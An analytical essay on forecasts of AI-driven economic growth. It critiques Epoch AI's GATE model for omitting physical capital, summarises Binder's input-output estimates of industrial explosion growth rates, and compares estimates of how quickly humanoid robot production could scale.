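Because the output equation is a Cobb-Douglas function, enough digital workers can make up for any shortage of machinery. If digital workers are unlimited and displaced people move freely into the remaining tasks, the labour aggregate could rise 1,000-fold once AI can do about 93% of tasks. With capital fixed, this would raise output by a factor of 1,000^0.65, or about 89.

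The GATE run starts with $125,000 of capital for each of the 3.6 billion workers. A 1,000-fold rise in labour reduces this to $125 per worker-equivalent. That might be enough for an AI doing accounting, since GATE counts its chips separately, but for an AI doing pipefitting, the $125 would have to cover the torch, the robot arm, the van and a share of the workshop.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting shares of income, output would instead change by a factor of

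1 / (0.35 + 0.65/1,000) ≈ 2.85

Even an infinite supply of labour could not raise it beyond 1/0.35, or about 2.9. The table gives the increase in output, with capital fixed, for other elasticities:

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GATE) | 4.5 | 89 | no limit |
| 0.87 | 4.1 | 38 | about 1,100 |
| 0.61 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
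| 0.50 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The values 0.45 and 0.87 are from GATE's documentation. They are the ends of a range that Knoblach and colleagues found in a 2019 review of past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Erdil and colleagues, however, use the range to set a different elasticity, the one between labour tasks, at 0.61. They set GATE's elasticity between capital and labour at one.

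This hardly matters for a tenfold rise in labour, because the results in the first column differ by a factor of two, but they differ by a factor of 37 for a 1,000-fold rise.

A richer world could invest more, so capital would grow, but the elasticity also controls how fast. Suppose the planner puts 40% of output into ordinary capital after the 1,000-fold rise. With GATE's adjustment costs and an elasticity of 0.5, the capital stock grows by about 18% a year, and output grows with it. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, output is so large relative to the capital stock that capital initially grows at a rate of about 320% a year.

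The elasticity could be above 0.5, because existing estimates come from human workers, who can only work part of the day. Digital workers could keep a machine that now runs 40 hours a week running for all 168, about four times as long. They might also find better ways to lay out a factory, and over decades firms could redesign their equipment. These possibilities suggest more than a 2.9-fold increase from today's capital, but far less than 89-fold. In physical work, digital workers can only use existing machines more intensively if those machines no longer need manual labor.

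### Epoch AI's own view of the omission

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks. They write that the distinction is "likely to be particularly consequential", because AI has made slower progress in the physical world and digital workers there may need a different production function. They left it out because it would make the model slower to compute and would be highly speculative, since there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of the main parameters of robot production.

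The first of these measurements is easier to approximate. Even Dingel and Neiman's rough figure of 54% of US wages would be better than the zero that GATE implicitly uses. Adding robots to the model would require estimates of their price, how long they last and how fast factories could make them. Those numbers are uncertain, but so are others in the model, including a training requirement that could be off by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

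Epoch AI wrote in its launch post for *GATE* (2025) that the model assumes "disembodied AIs" can perfectly replace human labour at every task, though in practice they will probably need equipment such as robots. Epoch AI connected the model's simplifications with some unrealistic results. For example, with the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI.

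The model's lack of robots helps explain that number. The planner knows that chips and research alone will eventually do all work, so it buys them early, and the launch post says it moves resources out of conventional capital to do so. If half of the work also needed robots, chips bought before the robots existed would be worth much less, and the planner would spend part of the money on the kind of factories it now neglects.

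GATE's growth rates are just as steep. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts picked out the default scenario's forecast that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI reported that growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, and that there is enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It advises readers to treat these results as a qualitative picture of how AI investment and growth interact. According to the documentation, GATE probably predicts poorly near and after full automation, which is also when a shortage of machines would matter most.

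GATE has three optional settings that slow growth. They reduce the incentive to invest in research, make investors unsure how far automation will go, and stop displaced workers from changing tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the world economy still grows by 12% a year with all three switched on, when AI does 40% of tasks. That 40% is close to the share of wages in jobs that people could do from home. However, the 12% is not a forecast for a world in which AI does only cognitive work, because the planner in that run is still investing in the expectation that chips may do the other 60% of tasks as well.

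### Adding robots to the model

According to Epoch AI's documentation as of December 2026, GATE's tasks include physical ones, but the model still does not account for bottlenecks particular to certain tasks, such as the need for robotics.

Users can imitate physical limits in three ways, none of them very good. They can cap the share of tasks that AI can ever do, at 80% for example. This represents physical work that machines never take over, but not work they take over slowly. Users can also raise the amount of training that AI needs, which produces a delay, but the planner can shorten it by buying more chips. Finally, they can give the fixed natural resource a weight. At the highest setting, 0.3, a 1,000-fold rise in labour increases output about 11-fold instead of 89-fold. But the supply of that resource never grows, whereas an economy can build more robots.

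Other researchers treat robots as a separate stage. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, for instance, describes an earlier phase in which AI directs human manual workers, because people are still useful for physical work but no longer for cognitive work. This phase could begin soon after AI masters cognitive work, since it needs no new machines. It increases the size of the physical economy by a moderate factor, until it reaches the limits of what people can do. Demand for more physical labour then drives the development of robots and of factories that run without people.

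GATE could represent this sequence with a second kind of capital. For a physical task, the amount of work done would be

T_i = L_i + min(N_i, B_i)

where B_i is the number of robots equipped for the task, each counted by the number of people whose work it can do. Robots would have their own price, rate of wear and adjustment costs, and ideally a construction lag. With B_i at zero, an AI system that has learned to braze adds nothing to the amount of brazing, however many chips it runs on. The planner would then have a reason to start building robots well before the software was ready, just as it now rushes to buy chips.

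## Growth rates calculated from input-output tables

How fast an economy could multiply its robots and factories depends on the inputs needed to make them. Governments collect much of this information in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel carmakers buy and how much electricity steelmakers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points.

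In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts, Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving uses input-output tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow once machines can do all work. He finds that output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, but that the first doubling would take four to five years starting from today's economy.

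### An economy with one industry

Imagine a single industry that makes everything, including its own machines. Each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs such as materials and electricity. It also requires 75 cents' worth of machines and buildings, which wear out at 8% a year, so replacing them takes another 6 cents. That leaves 44 cents. If nobody consumes anything, all of it goes into new machines and buildings, and the economy grows at

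g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.06) / 0.75 ≈ 0.59 a year

This is a continuous rate, so growth compounds during the year. The economy is 80% larger after one year and doubles in 1.2 years.

An economy's Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate it can reach by reinvesting everything it produces. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate it for any number of industries. Real economies grow far more slowly because they run out of workers. As Binder explains, a new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital.

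With more than one industry, growth also depends on the industries' relative sizes. Suppose making a dollar of machines uses 40 cents of steel. Producing a dollar of steel a year requires a stock of $1 of machines, producing a dollar of machines a year requires a stock of 50 cents of machines, and all machines wear out at 10% a year. An economy that makes $100 of machines and $40 of steel a year then needs a stock of $90 of machines. Of the $100 of new machines, $9 replace worn-out ones and $91 add to the stock, which grows by about 101% a year.

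Now suppose the economy also makes $100 of steel for consumers. The economy then needs $190 of machines, and after replacements only $81 of new machines are left to enlarge the stock. Growth falls to 0.43 a year, even though every machine still goes into production. Today's economy resembles this one because much of its capital is in industries that do little to produce more capital.

### The 398-industry version

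For many industries at once, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of outputs, one for each industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the capital it has to replace each year, and B the total capital it needs. Total output has to cover the inputs used up, the capital replaced and the capital added. A theorem in linear algebra guarantees that there is exactly one growth rate at which all industries can expand together, and one set of output proportions that achieves it.

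*The AI Industrial Explosion* takes A from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, using 398 industries. B and D come from the Bureau's figures on about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures. Binder adds $7 trillion for the roads, water systems and public power stations that private industry relies on. Equipment typically wears out at 10–20% a year and structures at 2–4%.

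The recipes in A and B are fixed, so the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero. A steel mill short of electricity, for example, cannot make up for it with extra software or labour. Fast growth in Binder's model therefore cannot come from generous assumptions about substitution. In GATE, by contrast, labour can replace capital, so unlimited digital workers can compensate for any shortage of machinery.

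### Robots and computing as two more industries

The 2017 tables contain no industry that makes capable robots, so Binder adds one, along with an industry that sells computing. The robot industry buys the same inputs as a mix of existing manufacturers (40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment), and its factories resemble car plants.

A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case, because it contains similar parts to a car. It works nearly every hour of the year and so replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour it does roughly $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A robot would replace fewer workers in jobs that have to be done while people are awake, such as fitting a heat pump in an occupied house, but a mine or factory can run all night.

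He uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, both for controlling the robot and for all cognitive work. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. By Carlsmith's estimate, it can replace about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year.

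### Results

The model's growth rate falls with each cost that Binder adds. The table gives annual growth rates for three levels of plant use. "Emergency" is the output that plants could reach by running day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and the next column is for plants that run without stopping.

| Costs included so far | Current use | Emergency | Every hour of the week | Doubling time at emergency use |
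|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

The central figure, before consumption, is 0.59 a year. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the emergency column and the one to its right, since robots could service machines faster than human crews do. These figures assume that a machine wears out at the same rate however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rates would be about 0.025 lower.

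Robots and computing lower the growth rate only slightly because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. At the fastest growth rate, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction makes up 19.5% and machinery 17.1%.

Binder also tests a case in which robot bodies cost $300,000 and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. At emergency use, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but a drop of about 40% seems significant. With the mining costs and lags included, growth in the tenfold case is roughly 0.37 a year. Adding consumption lowers this to roughly 0.18, or a doubling every four years.

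Computing could cost far more than ten times the central figure. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* estimates that dexterous movement requires 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. At the bottom of that range, each robot needs about $14,000 of server capacity. At the top, it needs about $14 million, which would take more than 50 years to earn back. Binder, replying to a comment as djbinder, accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth substantially, but he expects the effect to be short-lived because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling. That is plausible given past trends, but it would make the date of rapid growth depend as much on chips and software as on factories.

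*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with 45 industries each, as a check on the American data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data give implausibly high rates, the growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. The result therefore does not depend on peculiarities of American industry. The check does not cover China, the largest manufacturer, for which Binder could not find reliable data.

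### Metals, oil and electricity

A growing economy has to mine poorer ores. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that this would lower the ore grade to about 0.37% and raise the capital needed per tonne of copper by 40%, and that an economy ten times today's size would mine ore with 0.15% copper and need a little over three times as much capital per tonne as today.

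Even so, mining is too small a part of the economy for this to matter much. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. In deposits with less than about 0.1% copper, most of the metal is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium, which is abundant, long before copper grades fell that low.

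Oil is a harder limit. People have used about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel people burn in the meantime. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than there is. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

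The alternative is to electrify, which requires more capital. With emergency use and projected 2030 costs, growth is 0.50 a year if nuclear plants supply all power and 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. Binder has acknowledged that four hours of storage would not supply a solar-powered economy through the night, so the solar figure is probably too high for today's technology.

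These rates suggest that the central estimate is optimistic about energy. It accounts for both poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers growth only to 0.70 a year. Applying the same construction lags to the solar rate of 0.45 gives about 0.40 a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Including consumption lengthens the doubling time to roughly 3.5 years. Binder himself puts the doubling time of an electrified economy at closer to two years than one.

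### Waiting for buildings

Machines and buildings tie up resources before they produce anything. In a fast-growing economy this is expensive, because the same resources could have been multiplying elsewhere. If capital waits τ years before its first use, its effective cost rises by a factor of e^(gτ). In the one-industry example, the growth rate then has to satisfy

0.44 = 0.75 × g × e^(gτ)

A lag of half a year lowers growth from 0.59 to about 0.46. A two-year lag lowers it to 0.31 and raises the doubling time to 2.2 years. Long lags reduce growth less than one might expect, because when the economy grows more slowly, it forgoes less growth during a lag of a given length.

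The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials and machines throughout the project. The central estimate assumes a lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The chip plants cited in GATE's documentation took 1.6 to 2.2 years, which implies an average lag of about one year. If every structure in the economy took that long, growth before mining costs would be about 0.59 instead of 0.66.

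Planning and permits have little effect on this calculation because they tie up little capital. In an economy that already grows steadily, firms can apply for permits years ahead. The first wave of robot factories has no such head start, so a two-year wait for planning permission or a grid connection would delay it by the full two years.

### How much people consume

No country reinvests everything. For the last row of the results, Binder uses a standard formula for how much of its output a society should save:

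growth = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the Von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more. The figures in the table fit a ρ of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, a range over which the central economy would double every 1.4 to 2.8 years.

Binder also gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This implies a Von Neumann growth rate of about 0.83, above the central estimate of 0.59. At the central estimate, the same economy would double about every 28 months.

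### Faster methods and the energy limit

All these figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive workers and cheap capital. With robots, labour would be cheap and capital expensive, and a later part of the series estimates how much faster the economy could grow after adapting. Removing offices, drivers' cabs, payroll departments and other things that exist only for human staff would raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year (before mining costs). Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and more use of robot labour would bring it to between 1.3 and 1.4.

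Older production methods could also raise the growth rate. An American steel mill in 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. Allowing the economy to choose among methods from 1947 onwards, with most of the other improvements, gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. Binder's own estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

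He is most confident about removing the offices, and that seems right. The evidence for potential savings from less durable equipment is much weaker, because the AI system Claude estimated them component by component, without measurements of how far anyone could cut costs.

Energy limits how far better technology could raise the growth rate, because a power system cannot multiply faster than it generates the energy used to build it. If today's economy ran on solar power, electricity generation would take about 1.6 years to recoup its inputs, longer than any other industry, and would limit growth to 0.64 a year. But most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder considers very thin panels that last one year, and finds that they could double in number every ten days to a month, including the time to build their factories. This calculation assumes solar cells that nobody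 yet makes at scale, and it covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains and may well multiply more slowly.

### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann growth rate describes an economy that already has the right proportions. Today's economy has too few machine builders and too many shops and houses, and Binder estimates how long it would take to reach the right proportions.

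His simplest model has an automated sector that begins with no capital. Investors put a fraction f of national output Y into it every year, and it reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

change in K = gK + fY

If k is the amount of capital that produces a dollar of output a year, the automated sector matches the original economy after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f) years

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, close to the American average, T is about 4.5 years if investors contribute 13% of output. This is roughly what the United States now invests in structures, equipment and housing. If they contribute only 0.1%, T is about 12.5 years. Cutting the contribution by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, because most of the capital comes from the sector's own growth. (A sector growing this fast would need less than $3 of capital per dollar of output. Allowing for that shortens the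 4.5 years to about 3.6.)

The more detailed model divides the economy into 71 industries. At every moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. The planner has to keep consumption at today's level while moving as quickly as possible towards the mix of industries at which the economy grows fastest.

Machinery and metals double within months. Machinery is only 1.1% of American output today but would be 17.1% at the fastest growth rate, so the planner can divert a lot of other production into expanding it. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double because they already account for a large part of the economy and need several dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output. Since every other industry needs energy, Binder uses utilities as his measure of the whole economy.

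If plants run at emergency levels and there are no construction lags, utilities output doubles after 2.4 years, again by year 3.8 and a third time by year 4.9. At today's level of plant use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of what would be scrapped and houses contain little that is useful in a factory.

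Lags and consumption slow the transition further. The table gives the number of years until utilities output doubles, and then quadruples, at emergency use:

| Share of output saved | Lag | Years to double | Years to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | more than 10 |

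Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. This requires people to save much more than Americans do now. US private investment is about 18% of output, and at 20%, the closest rate he tested, doubling takes almost six years even without lags. But returns on investment would be far higher than today, so it is reasonable to expect more saving.

In the model, the number of robots grows from almost nothing to about 20 million in the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. If each robot replaced four workers, 20 million could do the work of 80 million people, about half of all American employment. The model can't be used to judge whether suppliers could deliver robots that fast, because it has no details of the robots' components.

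### What the planner knows

In the 71-industry model, the planner never builds the wrong factory, and every industry expands in time to supply its customers. Real investors would wait for one another, disagree about which robots work and sometimes go bankrupt. Binder accepts that investors may take a while to redirect their money, and that the first automated building projects may go slowly.

He replies to worries about slow adoption that nobody knows whether AI will match human workers in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years are "a rounding error". That is a fair answer to whether rapid growth will ever happen, but it is less helpful for judging how far off forecasts that omit physical capital are, since a few years may be most of their error. As a rough guide to the delay, the first doubling in the simple model takes about 8.7 years instead of 4.5 if hesitant investors put in 1% of output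 instead of 13%.

### Averages can hide a shortage

Even with 398 industries, each category is broad. The capital figures cover only about 70 groups, and each industry gets the average for its group. In the model, a chip plant and a thermostat factory therefore need the same amount of capital per dollar of output, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world. The robot industry is an average of four others, so a shortage of one type of gear or bearing would not show up in the results.

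Coarser tables give lower growth rates (0.71 with 71 industries, compared with 0.79 with 398), so using averages does not automatically make the rate too high. The rate could still be too high if the economy needs a part that only a few factories can make and whose production takes years to expand. One commenter on the series gave advanced chips as an example. djbinder answered that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that building more chip plants can make up for long lead times. He conceded that he had not studied the matter in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry.

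His answer works better for steady growth than for the transition. An economy that doubles every year can have enough chip plants under construction at any time to meet future demand. Today's economy doesn't have that many under construction, and we can learn little from the model about how long it would take to catch up. The detailed lag estimates also leave out waiting lists for equipment such as transformers, on the grounds that a transformer takes three months to make however long the queue is, but in the first few years the queue would add to the lag.

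The fixed recipes could bias the results in either direction. Firms would surely find better methods than those of 2017, which is why Binder calls the estimate conservative. But the tables record what inputs cost when industries buy them at ordinary volumes. They don't show what would happen if machinery makers tried to grow 16-fold relative to other industries, and Binder adjusts only for higher mining costs.

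### Who would want all this output?

A household can use only so many cars, and a fast-growing economy would mostly make things that no household wants, such as machine tools and steel beams. Investors would buy these for new factories as long as they expected to profit from what the factories made. The investment would stop if people did not want the final products.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new kinds of goods. This is a good answer for about the first three doublings, which multiply output by eight. He expects new technology to transform production before demand runs out.

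For later doublings, he relies more on competition. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equally large countries whose economies can grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might keep building factories even if its citizens had all they wanted. Arms races have no obvious upper limit, but governments would have to choose them, and the input-output tables cannot show whether they would.

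Weak demand can also slow growth without stopping it. In the savings formula, η is higher when people tire of extra goods more quickly. With an η of 3, twice the value that fits the table, the central economy would double every 4.2 years. Existing estimates of η come from people whose incomes rose by a few per cent a year, so they may not apply when incomes double every two or three years.

Demand limits automation less than it limits growth, because people already pay for the work that robots would take over. If each robot replaced four workers, replacing every American worker would take about 39 million robots. With emergency use of plants and no construction lags, the transition model reaches that number after about five years. By then utilities output has grown about eightfold, still less than Binder thinks is needed to make everyone as well off as a wealthy American.

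### Full automation from the start

Binder's model begins when machines can already do all the work, though they only need to be able to do it in manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. Whether people or machines do jobs such as teaching and hairdressing hardly affects the growth rate. He argues separately that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, and that a few tasks left to people would not hold growth back for long.

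If the first claim is wrong, the transition is delayed. Suppose AI could do all cognitive tasks in 2032 but robots could not wire a factory until 2042. The four to five years would then run from 2042, and the calculation would not help predict the ten years before that. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) similarly commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

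*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the usual forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". Forecasts that cover the next few decades could equally be predictions that full automation will happen late.

The wait after robots become capable could also be shorter than four to five years if firms expand machinery, power and chip production beforehand, either because partial automation is already profitable or because they expect full automation to follow. Binder thinks the economy will probably have moved some way in this direction by the time full automation is possible, but his model starts from the economy's 2017 proportions and so leaves out any such shift.

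## How fast robots could be built

Binder's transition model has 20 million robots at work in its fourth year but leaves open whether suppliers could deliver that many. Other researchers have estimated how many robots the world could make, based on the parts robots need, factory floors or past industrial booms. Their estimates range from 1.5 million to 1 billion humanoid robots (robots shaped roughly like humans) a year within three to five years of a surge in demand.

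### Wartime booms as a guide

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. They mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which would matter only once many capable robots were at work.

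Manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it starts from a tiny number and because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They have more trust in the figures for quadrupeds, four-legged robots that firms use for inspection and security. Output of quadrupeds doubles every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, doubles about every eight years.

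To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed this up, they collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock, and the ratio between the two:

| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
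| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range of the most comparable cases, leaving out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then imagine the shock coming at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has slowed to nine months, or 2.5-fold growth per year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth per year. After three years at that rate, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

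The upper end is hard to believe. It applies the ratio from the fighter planes, whose output grew 2.8-fold a year, to a product that was already growing almost that fast. The result is three years of 5.5-fold growth, faster than anything in the table.

### Factories and staff

Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual there. In most Western countries such projects take two years or more. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

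Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, to estimate how many factories the world would need. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet of floor space and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for car plants. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

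These figures rest on planned output. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so the assumed output per square foot is at least 12 times what the factory has achieved. Agility plans to employ 500 people there. At the same number of staff per square foot, the 20 giant plants would employ nearly 800,000. Larger factories would probably need fewer workers per square foot, as Denain and Rivière expect. Most of the jobs need little advanced training, so firms could train people during construction.

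### The gears in the joints

A motor spins fast but with little force. A reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Humanoid robots need one at each major joint, typically 20 to 40 in all, and the gears have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of robot components with the number that each robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, for example, so even a hundredfold rise in robot production would hardly strain them. Other parts are much scarcer. The table shows how many humanoids a year the whole current supply could support, if no other industry used any of it:

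| Component | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (for load-bearing joints) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (common in elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

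Planetary and cycloidal reducers set the lowest limit. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. More dexterous robots would lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But robots in warehouses and light manufacturing can do a lot with simple grippers.

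Reducers are easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. With a surge, they think output could grow 10-fold to 30-fold.

Building ten million humanoids a year would take more than twice today's supply of servo motors, the most plentiful part in the table, so makers of every part listed, not just reducers, would have to expand at the same time. The limits for parts other than reducers are probably too low, however, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

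### What three years could deliver

Denain and Rivière's final estimates are for the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the assumed shock:

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

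The humanoid numbers are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison because firms would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production. Reaching 5–10 million would require reducer makers to expand aggressively and several waves of factories to open on time. Denain and Rivière separately estimate that a 10-fold to 30-fold rise in reducer output could supply enough reducers for 5–15 million humanoids.

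Reaching 1.5–3 million from the assumed 200,000 requires 2- to 2.5-fold growth a year. That is no faster than the growth assumed just before the shock, so a boom in the low range would only continue the existing trend. The middle range requires 2.9- to 3.7-fold growth a year, which is about as fast as wartime fighter production grew, or somewhat faster.

If the middle range were right and growth continued for a fourth year, the world would have built roughly 14 to 28 million humanoids, which is consistent with the 20 million robots in Binder's model. The low range would give far fewer. Quadrupeds, arms and wheeled machines would add to either total, though a quadruped without arms cannot do jobs such as installing a heat pump.

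### Converting the car industry

*How quickly could robots scale up?*, by Todd, gets a far larger number by comparing the weight of cars and robots. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If carmakers switched to making humanoids and kept half of this capacity, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

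Weight is a poor guide to how much manufacturing a product needs. Denain and Rivière estimate that a square foot of factory can make about as many humanoids as cars, so converting every car plant in the world would yield around 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of the estimate based on weight. Making a billion would also require 2,000 times the current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers, which car plants don't make.

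Readers raised similar objections in the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, and that people would still want cars. Todd accepted that the extra joints might halve his figure, but replied that he was estimating only to the nearest factor of ten. He also passed on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's lithium production.

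Todd expects a much slower expansion without the car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles every year. At 30% annual growth, a rate many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI systems convert existing factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War, and the robot economy makes a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The scenario cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons itself. But the plant performs only the last stages of making a car. The steelworks, mines, battery factories and power stations that supply it weigh far more, and a robot economy would have to copy them too.

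Solar panels are a useful check, since manufacturers have expanded production for decades. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976. That sounds explosive, but spread over almost half a century it is growth of about 1.3-fold a year. The table sets this and other past expansions beside the growth that the robot estimates require:

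| Past expansion or estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Solar capacity since 1976 | about 1.3-fold |
| Tesla's car production, in many of its years | more than 2-fold |
| Humanoids: 200,000 a year to 1.5–3 million in three years | 2.0 to 2.5-fold |
| US fighter planes after the wartime shock | 2.8-fold |
| Humanoids: 200,000 a year to 5–10 million in three years | 2.9 to 3.7-fold |
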